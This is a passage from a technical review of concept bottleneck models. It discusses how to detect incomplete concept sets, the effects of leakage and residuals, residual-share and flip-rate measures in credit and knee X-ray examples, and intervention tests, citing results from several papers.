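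If an auditor has no predictor trained on true concepts, a large gap between the hard and soft versions of a model is a useful warning that the concept set is incomplete. The gap is about 60 points on PartImageNet and close to zero on birds. But its size is a poor measure of how much is missing. On Pascal-Part, three hard models with the same concept set and nearly the same concept accuracy scored 52%, 58% and 70% at the task, so the gap to the standard soft model ranged from 10 to 28 points. Much of that difference must come from how well each model trained.

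Researchers also create incomplete sets by removing concepts from a larger list. On a version of the bird data with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained model, which leaks very little, with a model that had 500 additional unnamed units. The independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time, and the model with extra units 73.3%. After a few corrections, the model with extra units was more accurate than the other model with all 22 concepts corrected, so it was using more than those concepts.

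*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a linear classifier on the true concepts as its reference predictor, which suits a comparison with other linear models. But if the outcome depends on combinations of concepts, a linear classifier will make a complete concept set look incomplete. An auditor should also fit a more flexible predictor, such as a small neural network, and test it on new cases.

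### Curves and nonsense concepts

In another test, Alshami and colleagues remove concepts from a trained model one at a time, starting with those that most affect the score for the correct class. They also do the reverse, masking every concept and then restoring the most influential ones first. A model that recovers quickly depends on a compact set of concepts, a property they call "output completeness".

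This test has the same weakness as a completeness score based on the model's own soft values. On PartImageNet, the average accuracy along the restoration curve was 0.65 for the standard soft model and about 0.10 for the hard ones. Most of that difference reflects their final accuracies of 71% and about 10%. The soft model does well because restoring each "concept" also restores the information leaked through it.

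An auditor can draw a more useful curve by training a new predictor on the true values of one concept, then two, and so on, and plotting the accuracy of each. If accuracy is still rising when the last concept is added, more concepts of the same kind would probably help. If it levels off well below the black box's accuracy, the missing information may be of a different kind, though the odd-or-even example shows that a curve can stay flat until the last concept.

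Replacing the concepts with nonsense is another good check. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a bottleneck model random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as its concepts. It still classified over 85% of the images in a 100-class dataset correctly. The reason is that both stages of the model were linear. If $W_c$ turns the image summary $e$ into concept scores and $W_f$ turns those scores into a prediction, then

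$$W_f W_c\, e = W e$$

and training can find whatever single matrix $W$ works best, almost regardless of the concept names. With a non-linear step in the concept encoder, random words lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, but this still left it far above the 1% expected from guessing. Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant with irrelevant concept sets should be standard practice. If the irrelevant set does about as well, the model's accuracy is no evidence that the real list is complete.

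A high completeness score also doesn't rule out a residual. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a model whose concepts capture everything relevant to the task, but which also uses an unnamed neuron computed from the same information. The completeness score is 1, even though part of the decision depends on this neuron, whose value nobody can interpret.

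### A missing concept, a badly detected one, or noise?

A model can make errors because the list lacks a concept, because the model detects a listed concept badly, or because the outcome is partly random. Skirzyński and colleagues separated the first two causes using images of cartoon robots. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat. Of the ten foot shapes, five pointed and five flat, only six appeared in the training images. The researchers imitated annotators who list those six shapes as separate concepts instead of using one concept for pointed feet. In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes, so every foot concept was correctly marked "no" and the list could not express whether their feet were pointed.

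| Concept set | Accuracy, no corrections | Accuracy, all concepts corrected | Corrected, new foot shapes | Corrected, other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (7 concepts) | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91% | 93% |
| Six foot shapes listed separately (12 concepts) | 77.6% | 85.7% | 77% | 92% |

The model with the complete set detected whether a robot had knees no better than chance. Correcting at most one concept per robot, most often this one, raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. Corrections also helped the model with the incomplete set, but its accuracy stayed below the black box's 88% even with every concept corrected. Its remaining errors were concentrated among robots with new foot shapes.

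An auditor can apply the same reasoning to the knee model by replacing its predicted concepts with the radiologists' values. If the model was trained on soft scores, the auditor should also train a new label predictor on those values, because the old one may do badly simply from losing leaked information. Errors that disappear were due to poor detection. Errors that remain need a comparison with a black box and a second opinion on the outcome:

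| Cause of the errors | After correcting all concepts | Black box on the remaining cases | Second expert's view of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly detected concept | Errors mostly disappear | Not needed | Not needed |
| Missing concept | Errors remain, often in one subgroup | Often right | Usually agrees with the record |
| Noise in the outcome | Errors remain, usually spread widely | Wrong about as often | Often disagrees with the record |

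The comparison is necessary because accuracy on true concepts alone cannot separate a missing concept from noise. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, prove this for a simplified model in which concepts follow normal distributions and the outcome depends on a weighted sum. The best possible accuracy from the listed concepts is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{S}{U + \sigma^2}}$$

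Here $S$ is the strength of the signal in the listed concepts, including anything about missing concepts that can be predicted from them. $U$ is the signal in missing concepts that cannot be predicted from the listed ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcome. Since $U$ and $\sigma^2$ appear only as a sum, different combinations of the two can give the same accuracy.

Suppose $S = 3$ and the sum is 1, so the listed concepts allow an accuracy of 83%. If the whole sum is noise, no model can do better. If 0.75 comes from a missing concept and 0.25 is noise, a model that uses all the concepts can reach 92%. A black box with 92% accuracy would show that a concept is missing. A black box with 83% accuracy would be weaker evidence that the whole sum is noise, because it may have failed to learn something that the input contains.

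The formula also shows how a missing concept can escape notice. Suppose a lender's list omits "recently changed jobs", which raises the risk of default, and most people who recently changed jobs also have irregular income. Irregular income then supplies much of the missing signal, so accuracy hardly falls. But the predictor gives irregular income too much weight, because that weight includes part of the effect of changing jobs. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. An applicant with irregular income who has held the same job for years would lose points for a risk that does not apply to her, while the completeness score would remain high.

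### Looking for the cases that the list cannot describe

Average accuracy can hide a gap that matters greatly to a few people. The knee model lacks a concept for cysts because they were too rare in the training images. Suppose cysts appear in 4% of knees, and knowing about them would correct the grade in 40% of those cases. Adding the concept would raise overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, which an auditor could easily dismiss. But among patients with cysts, the gap in accuracy between using the concepts and using the full image would be 40 points.

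The auditor should compare the black box with the predictor trained on true concepts separately for each grade, hospital, type of machine and group of patients. With many comparisons, some groups will show a gap by chance, so the auditor should confirm any gap on new cases.

Expert review can then suggest what is missing. Radiologists could examine pairs of knees that have identical concept labels but different grades, and describe how they differ. They could also look at cases where the black box was right but the true concepts gave the wrong grade. The auditor should mix these with ordinary cases without identifying them, because reviewers who expect a missing finding are likely to report one. If the reviewers propose "cyst", someone should label it in a fresh sample and check whether adding it to the concept set narrows the gap.

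The black box's higher accuracy may also come from something that doesn't belong in the concept list. If one hospital treats more severe cases and its X-rays carry a distinctive marker, the marker will help predict the grade. The list is then incomplete by the formal definition, but adding "hospital marker" would make the model worse for patients elsewhere. A gap in accuracy shows that the input contains more information about the recorded outcome than the concepts do, and an expert has to judge whether a diagnosis or loan decision should use it.

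If the auditor suspects that a particular concept is missing, a *probe* can test whether the model represents it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the model's internal values. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with CEM, which represents each concept by a vector. A probe trained on robots with the new foot shapes could tell pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time, but probes trained on the familiar shapes were right about the new ones only 30% to 90% of the time. The information was therefore present, but in a form that a model trained on familiar shapes could not reliably use, and CEM remained no more accurate than the black box after corrections. Even a successful probe does not show that the model's decisions depend on the concept.

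### Methods that propose missing concepts

Researchers have tried to automate the search in several ways. Yeh and colleagues look for directions in a network's activations that maximise the completeness score. They add penalties to keep the image patches that match each direction similar to one another and the directions themselves distinct. They then divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. People still have to name the directions. Yeh and colleagues note that if a set of concepts scores highly but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on things that are hard to explain.

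Feng and colleagues have a language model propose named concepts, and use data to accept or reject them. Their method starts with a small set, removes one concept and finds which phrases in the records best predict the outcome given the others. The language model sees a summary of these phrases from a random part of the data, often half, and suggests a replacement, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" It then answers that question for every record. In the basic version, the method accepts the replacement with probability

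$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{new set})}{p(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{current set})}\right)$$

A concept that makes the held-out outcomes half as likely therefore still has a 50% chance of acceptance, which keeps the search from settling too early. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges on the best concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's initial suggestions are poor.

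To test this, they simulated an outcome from five facts in real hospital notes: whether the patient had used alcohol, tobacco or recreational drugs, and whether the patient was unemployed or retired. With 400 notes, the method predicted the outcome as well as a model that received the five true concepts. It also recovered the true concepts better than the other automated methods, although it did not single out one of several nearly identical versions of the smoking concept. These are familiar medical questions, so the test is weaker evidence that the method would find a concept that a language model would not suggest.

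The benefit was less certain on real outcomes. A hospital's existing model for predicting whether heart failure patients would be readmitted had an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Adding four concepts from clinical notes raised it to 0.64, but the test included only 500 patients and the 95% interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the new concepts 2.5 out of 3 for relevance on average, while concepts from other methods averaged 2.1 or less. Some of the new concepts suggested practical steps, such as making sure that patients had follow-up appointments.

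Less careful automated methods of choosing concepts did badly on the robots. Skirzyński and colleagues asked a language model to list 12 concepts, and the resulting bottleneck model had an accuracy of 72.7%. Correcting every concept lowered its accuracy to 64.1%, because the model had relied on leaked information that the corrections removed. With a list of single words ranked by CLIP, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.4% after corrections. With the complete list of seven concepts, accuracy after corrections was 92.0%.

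Tapli and colleagues propose screening a concept list before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept name matches an image, and the analyst converts the 100 highest scores to probabilities and calculates their entropy. Low entropy means that only a few concepts match strongly. On the 100-class dataset, a relevant list scored 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57, out of a maximum of 4.61. The difference was much smaller on birds, where even the human-written attributes scored 4.31. This check can detect irrelevant concepts but not missing ones, since removing half of a good list could leave the entropy just as low.

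Parisini and colleagues look for missing concepts by checking for contradictions among the listed ones. In news headlines, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with the strength of feeling. If a sarcasm detector has concepts only for positive and negative sentiment, the missing strength of feeling pushes both in the same direction when they should move in opposite ones. The test uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in a network's activations that might represent missing concepts. It flags a pair of listed concepts if one of these directions relates to them in this contradictory way, counting only effects that matter for the prediction.

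The contradiction score fell when the researchers added the missing concept, both for sarcasm and for telling gulls from terns (p = 0.049 in each case). This evidence is thin because each result comes from ten splits of one dataset and the researchers chose concepts they knew to be in conflict. In simulations, the score was higher when the missing concepts conflicted with the listed ones than when they were unrelated. The test could therefore fail to show that cysts are missing from the concept set if cysts occur independently of spurs and narrowing.

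All these methods need expert review. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that automatic discovery can produce concepts a specialist would consider spurious or irrelevant. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that methods based on language models work only for concepts people can put into words and the model understands, which may exclude specialised fields. Models built from automatic lists also tend to be less accurate than black boxes. Tapli and colleagues found a nine-point gap on the 100-class dataset, but they closed about a third of it by training the bottleneck to imitate a black box, without changing the concepts. Either the original training had been inadequate or the new training added leakage, so the gap does not show how many concepts were missing.

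### Why not just add more concepts?

Every new concept needs labels, so if experts assess each case separately, their work grows in proportion to the number of concepts. Labelling all 312 attributes in the full bird dataset for each of its 11,788 photographs would take almost 3.7 million judgements. Language models reduce this work, but existing methods may still have to label hundreds or thousands of candidate concepts in every record. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this labelling by keeping about five concepts at a time and replacing them over about five rounds.

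More concepts also create more opportunities for error. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with a model that checks Sudoku boards, where a board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. If the model misjudges each one independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that it rejects a valid board is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27}$$

A model that accepts a board only if every concept holds will reject 24% of valid boards when the error rate is 1% per concept. Most medical and credit models are less fragile because they add up evidence instead. But each new concept must still be checked for grounding and leakage, and overlapping concepts, such as "black" and "dark", make it harder to tell which one a decision depended on.

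A longer list of concepts may not be more complete. The incomplete set for the robots had 12 concepts and the complete one had seven, because the incomplete set listed six specific foot shapes in place of the general concept "pointed feet". Adding the four missing shapes would have fixed the problem only until an eleventh shape appeared, whereas "pointed feet" would have covered them all.

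## What should a developer do when concepts are missing?

Adding a missing concept works only if someone can name it and label it reliably. Otherwise, a developer can use only hard concepts and accept lower accuracy, use soft concepts and accept leakage, add a residual, or have the model refer some cases to a person.

### The price of each design on one task

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these options on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Its short list of eight concepts, such as "shoes" and "tops", cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt, because all three are tops. A longer list adds three concepts for the season. The paper's own design, CREAM, lets each class depend only on the concepts that the developer has linked to it, and makes the residual optional.

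| Design | Accuracy, 8 concepts | Accuracy, 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100% |
| Hard concepts, predicted one after another | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Hard concepts, with correlations modelled | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| CREAM without a residual | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Standard soft CBM | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| CREAM with a residual | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Black box | 92.7% | 92.7% |

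With eight concepts, the models that could use only those concepts scored 35 to 40 points below the black box. The standard CBM avoided this loss through leakage, meaning that its concept scores carried extra information about the input. This put its accuracy 31 points above what the true concepts can support. When the researchers replaced its concept scores with the correct values, its accuracy fell to about 60%.

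Adding three more concepts nearly eliminated the problem and brought CREAM, without a residual, within half a point of the black box. The season labels appear to follow from the type of garment, so real concept lists will rarely be this easy to complete. But if someone can identify the missing concepts, adding them is the best option, because the explanation then needs no unnamed part.

A developer should measure how much accuracy a strict bottleneck loses before rejecting it. If a credit model with hard concepts is half a point less accurate than a black box at predicting default, the lender gives up little accuracy and gets reasons it can state. In a diagnostic system, a loss of 35 points would mean many more wrong diagnoses.

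### Making hard concepts more accurate

Hard concepts lose some accuracy even when no concepts are missing, because a conventional hard model predicts each concept separately and may predict that the same animal has both fur and scales. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) had the encoder predict concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. They tested this on two datasets with complete concept lists.

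The new model got all 112 concepts right in 81.4% of the bird photographs, compared with 68.0% for the conventional hard model. It identified the species correctly in 81.7%, one percentage point below the best soft model. A soft model trained with little weight on the concept labels ($\lambda = 0.01$) did about as well on species, at 82.1%, but got every concept right in only 0.1% of photographs.

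The other dataset contained hospital records from 17,289 patients, and the task was to predict a score that warns of deterioration. The sequential hard model predicted both the concepts and the score most accurately, but each round of its training took about seven times as long as a soft model's.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another design that models how concepts depend on each other. One of its tests for leakage shuffles the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on that meaning should then do no better than chance. The new design showed no sign of leakage, while a label-free model with continuous scores leaked strongly. Designs like these make better use of the listed concepts, but they cannot supply information missing from the list.

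### The dispute over leakage

Most researchers in the field regard leakage as a defect, for three reasons. First, Havasi and colleagues argue that a reader cannot tell whether a high concept score means the concept is present or the score is carrying other information. Second, correcting the score erases that other information, so an accurate correction can make the prediction worse. Third, the leaked information may be a shortcut that fails on new data. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises men by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Marconato, Parisini and their colleagues, among others, have raised such safety concerns.

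Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always harmful. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list every concept a future task will need, so incomplete lists are normal. When concepts are missing, a model can be accurate only if the label predictor gets information about the outcome in some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts a residual as leakage, and calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions.

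*Sufficiency* requires the residual $R$ to hold everything that the input $X$ reveals about the outcome $Y$ beyond the concepts $C$:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

In the earlier knee example, the X-ray contained 0.3 bits of information about the grade that the radiologists' labels lacked. A sufficient residual would carry all 0.3 bits.

*Localization* requires the information about each concept to sit in the part of the model that an intervention changes. For a model with one shared residual, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write the condition as

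$$I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for concept $i$ and the subscript $-i$ means all the other concepts. The spur score should add as much to the model's other information as a true spur label adds to the other true labels. If the residual also encodes the spur, the left side shrinks towards zero, because the score no longer adds anything. A radiologist who corrected the score might then see no change in the grade.

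To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It measures the error in the outcome after all the concept scores have been replaced with the true values $c$, while the residual $r(x)$ stays as it was:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, r(x)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. The argument for localization is less rigorous. Since training supplies the true concepts, there is no benefit to encoding them again in the residual, and neural networks tend to learn the simpler solution. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when calculating $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$. Those neurons learned to predict their assigned concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve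 of 0.81.

### What the bird experiment shows

The main test is the previous section's comparison on 22 bird concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed neurons, which Espinosa Zarlenga trained with the extra loss, scored 73.3%, while an independently trained model scored 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.937 and 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model's label predictor gives to each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five. This was not significantly different from the 4.45 shared by two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the extra loss, the hybrid model's overlap fell to 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who considers the independent model interpretable should not also consider the hybrid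 interpretable.

The result is good evidence that the two models give the named concepts similar importance. It does not show how much the unnamed neurons contribute to a prediction. Suppose the five largest weights are 1.0 each and the 500 unnamed neurons have weights of 0.02 each. If every input equals 1, the five concepts contribute 5 points and the unnamed neurons contribute 10. An unnamed neuron's value also has no fixed range, so a neuron with a small weight can contribute a lot when its value is large.

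Similar weights can produce different decisions. One model is right 25.7 percentage points more often than the other, so the two must disagree on at least about a quarter of the photographs. This is hard to avoid because sufficiency requires the residual to carry everything that the concepts lack. The less complete the list of concepts, the more the decision must depend on the residual, and nothing in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ limits the residual's influence.

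Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such concerns that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But a strict bottleneck with hard concepts does fully explain its own output, however poor that output is, though it cannot explain the real outcome. A doctor may reasonably prefer the more accurate model despite its leakage, since she can check the X-ray for findings that aren't on the list. A credit applicant, however, needs to know why the lender refused her, and she cannot inspect the part of the decision that the listed concepts don't explain.

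Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that a model can satisfy localization exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, yet correcting its concepts can still increase its error by any amount. This can happen because the residual stays fixed during a correction, and the predictor may have learned to rely on a particular combination of residual and concept error. Suppose the encoder misses spurs in X-rays from one machine, and the model learns to use the residual to raise the grade by one for that machine. If a radiologist then corrects the spur score, the model counts the spur twice.

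They also trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting every concept improved performance on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the error reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy. Most increases were small, but they were more common with less complete lists, which are the reason for including a residual.

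### A refusal that the named concepts do not explain

Suppose a lender's model adds up contributions towards refusal, each measured relative to an average applicant, and the lender refuses anyone whose total exceeds 0.8. One applicant gets 0.4 from a short credit history, 0.3 from high use of credit and 0.9 from an unnamed residual. Her total is 1.6, so the lender refuses her and sends a notice giving short history and high use of credit as the reasons.

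Both factors did count against her, but the notice is misleading. Together they contribute only 0.7, so the lender would have approved her if the residual had been average. If she waits several years and pays down her cards until both contributions are zero, the residual's 0.9 will still be enough for a refusal. She could not learn this from the notice, or whether the residual reflects an error in her records or the neighbourhood where she shops.

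Adding "other information" to the notice would not solve the problem, because US lenders must give specific reasons. The lender would have to find out what the residual responded to in her case, or stop using it to refuse people. Even if the label predictor weighed short history and high use of credit exactly as a strict bottleneck does, the residual would still have caused the refusal.

Two numbers would reveal the problem. The *residual share* is the size of the residual's contribution $r$ as a proportion of all the contributions, where $a_j$ is the contribution of concept $j$:

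$$\text{residual share} = \frac{|r|}{|r| + \sum_j |a_j|} = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3} \approx 56\%$$

The other is whether the decision flips when the lender sets the residual to its average. Neither is enough by itself, as a comparison with two more applicants shows:

| Applicant | Short history | High use of credit | Residual | Total | Residual share | Decision with an average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
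| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 56% | Approve |
| B | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.90 | 31% | Refuse |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 12% | Approve |

Applicant B would have been refused even without the residual, but it was the second-largest factor and outweighed her high use of credit. For applicant C, the residual was small but changed the outcome. A lender should therefore record both numbers for every refusal. If the label predictor is not a weighted sum, the contributions depend on how the analyst divides joint effects, but the flip test still works.

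A developer should calculate the flip rate separately for refusals. Suppose 50,000 people apply, the lender refuses 5,000, and the residual turns 1,000 approvals into refusals. The residual then changes only 2% of all decisions but accounts for 20% of refusals.

The developer should also report results for each group of applicants separately, because a residual matters most where the concept list is weakest. In the clothing experiment, the residual's output was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the eight concepts identify, but varied widely for shirts and T-shirts. A lender's residual might similarly have little effect on decisions about salaried employees but decide most refusals of self-employed people. Results for small groups are less certain. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, a flip rate measured on 1,000 refusals has a 95% margin of error of at most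 4.3 percentage points, compared with at most 13.6 points for 100 refusals.

### Published ways to measure and limit the residual

Researchers already use a version of the flip test. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra define the Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of cases whose predicted outcome stays the same when the residual no longer depends on the input. They remove this dependence by averaging the model's prediction over the residual values from the training data. The flip rate is 1 minus the score.

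Havasi and colleagues also built a residual that the user can switch off for a single prediction. In their version, a small network estimates which residual values usually accompany the concepts in question, and the model averages over those values. If a lender's residual partly repeats the information that an applicant has a short credit history, this method keeps that part and removes only what the concepts could not have predicted. Debot and Marra's method removes both, which makes it a stricter test of whether a decision depended on the residual, so a developer should state which method it used. Neither method changes soft concept scores, so the auditor should also round those scores to catch leakage through them.

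Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residuals, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. They then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the residual. On a task of judging whether a face looks young, this moved much of the weight from unnamed neurons to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The penalty cannot help where the residual holds information the task needs, and the developer then has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

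Like leakage, a residual may make up for a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose default is likely when an applicant has either a short history or high use of credit, but not both. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule, so a model that uses one would send the combination through the residual, although no concept is missing. Debot and Marra show that a more flexible predictor can remove the need for a residual in such cases. A short list of rules would be flexible enough and still readable.

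Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tried another approach, which is to separate the residual from the concepts. This stops the residual from repeating the concepts, but a fully separate residual can still determine the outcome. Applicant A's 0.9 might have nothing to do with her credit history or her use of credit.

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the residual by switching it off at random during training, typically 80% of the time, so that the model learns to use the concepts where it can. They also propose a measure called Concept Channel Importance:

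$$\text{CCI} = \frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c + \phi_r}$$

Here $\phi_c$ and $\phi_r$ are the average improvements in the model's predictions from the concepts and from the residual, calculated with Shapley values. The recommended CCI is above 0.5, which means the concepts contribute more than the residual across the whole dataset.

A CCI above 0.5 is too weak a threshold for individual decisions. On the clothing data with eight concepts, the true concepts support an accuracy of 60%, but CREAM with its restricted residual reached 92.4%. It must therefore have used information outside the concepts to label at least 32% of the pictures correctly. A lender could likewise report a CCI above 0.5 even if the residual caused a third of its rejections.

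Removing the residual entirely can reduce performance in large models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on a language model built on concepts. Without the residual, the concepts accounted for 100% of the model's internal state by construction. However, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a text, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the residual.

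### Referring cases to a person

A developer can also let the model abstain. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) describes a bottleneck model that can abstain from predicting a concept, and Verghese and colleagues mention later work on models that defer concepts to experts. This helps when a listed concept is hard to detect, such as a spur in a blurred X-ray, but not when a concept is missing, because the model may predict every finding on its list with high confidence while the patient has a cyst that the list omits.

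A flipped decision is a better warning of a missing concept. If the knee model gives grade 3 with its residual and grade 2 without it, the system could show the radiologist both grades and ask her to look for something the listed findings don't cover. She might find a cyst, or a hospital marker that should not affect the grade.

In the lending example, this rule would send 1,000 of the 5,000 refusals to loan officers, which would take 500 hours at half an hour each. The officers would need the full bank record and would have to work out and record their own reasons. An officer who simply confirmed applicant A's refusal would leave her with the same incomplete notice.

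A lender that cannot afford the reviews could base refusals on the concepts alone. Applicants A and C would then get their loans, and the lender could tell applicant B that short history and high use of credit were the complete reasons for the refusal, provided that the concept scores themselves do not leak. The lender would have extra defaults among people it would have refused had it used the residual, but it can estimate these from past loans before it chooses.

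## Does changing a concept change the decision as the explanation implies?

The lender's reasons for refusing applicant B imply a prediction that an auditor can check. If the lender decides on the concepts alone, her short credit history contributes 1.2 points towards refusal and her high use of credit contributes 0.8. With an average credit history, her total should fall from 2.0 to 0.8, which is just low enough for approval.

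An *intervention test* checks this in four steps. The auditor chooses a concept, sets its score to a new value, reruns the label predictor with the other scores unchanged, and compares the result with what the explanation implies. If $\hat{c}$ is the list of concept scores and $v$ is the new value for concept $j$, the observed change is

$$d_j = f(\hat{c}_1, \dots, v, \dots, \hat{c}_k) - f(\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_j, \dots, \hat{c}_k)$$

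Suppose applicant B's total falls only to 0.95. Then the explanation was right that her short history counted against her, but it overstated how much, and the lender would still refuse her.

If $f$ is a weighted sum, $d_j$ is the concept's weight times $(v - \hat{c}_j)$. An explanation that lists those weights will always pass, even if the concept has the wrong name, so the test provides no information beyond the weights themselves. The test is more useful when the lender takes its reasons from an approximation of the model, when the effect of one concept depends on another, or when a vector or a residual carries further information.

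The auditor also has to choose $v$. A probability can be set to 0 or 1, but a logit has no natural minimum or maximum, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". In CEM, each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects between them. The model computes both vectors from the image, so setting "spur" to "absent" can leave other information about the patient in place.

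### Correcting a concept or setting a false one

A *correction* replaces a wrong concept score with the true value to see whether the prediction improves. This requires knowing the true concepts and outcomes. A *counterfactual* intervention sets a concept to a value that is false for the patient to see whether the prediction changes by the expected amount. For example, if a knee has a spur, the auditor can set the spur score to "absent" and measure how much the predicted grade changes. The new grade can't be checked for accuracy because the same knee without a spur doesn't exist, but the counterfactual test needs no labels.

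An auditor can also set many concepts to wrong values at once. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both this and ordinary corrections, because a model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both. The paper's own design lost more accuracy than CEM when every concept was wrong, which suggests that CEM relied more on information other than the concepts.

### Correcting the knee model

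The best-known correction experiment, by Koh and colleagues, used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts. The model predicted a Kellgren-Lawrence grade on a scale from 0 to 3, because the researchers had merged the two lowest grades. They simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the values already in the dataset, in a fixed order they had worked out on separate images. Two corrections reduced the root mean square error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3.

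The effect of correcting concepts depended on how the model was trained. The independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A jointly trained model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. Corrections also helped less when they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a weighted sum, even though accuracy before corrections was similar. They could not explain this result, which matters because most bottleneck models use weighted sums.

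The experiment is good evidence that the label predictor uses its concept inputs, but it probably overstates how much a radiologist would help. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so each correction supplies part of the answer. The simulated radiologist also never disagreed with the dataset, though a real one sometimes would.

### Which concepts to correct first

Expert time is expensive, so later researchers looked for the corrections that help most. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of choosing them. Halving the error on the bird photographs took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the concepts with scores closest to 0.5 were corrected first.

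Another rule estimates how much the prediction would change if an expert checked concept $i$:

$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y}\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to "absent" and "present". The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The rule weights each possible answer by the probability the model gives it. It was the best practical rule on the skin images in SkinCon, although its advantage over random choice was smaller than the gains on birds.

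An expert can often determine several related concepts at once, such as every label for wing colour. When Shin and colleagues counted groups of related concepts instead of single ones, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) distinguishes static policies, which use the same order of concepts for every case, from dynamic policies, which set the order separately for each case.

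A curve of accuracy against the number of corrections depends on the order in which concepts are corrected, as well as on the model. An auditor should fix the order in advance and include a random one for comparison. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first leaves until last the ones that the model gets confidently wrong, which may be the ones that mislead a reader most.

### Why rising accuracy is weak evidence

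Espinosa Zarlenga regards a model's response to concept corrections as a practical test of whether it uses its concepts properly. The test can distinguish a model whose predictions don't depend on its concepts from one whose predictions depend on them to some degree, but faithfulness requires much more than some dependence.

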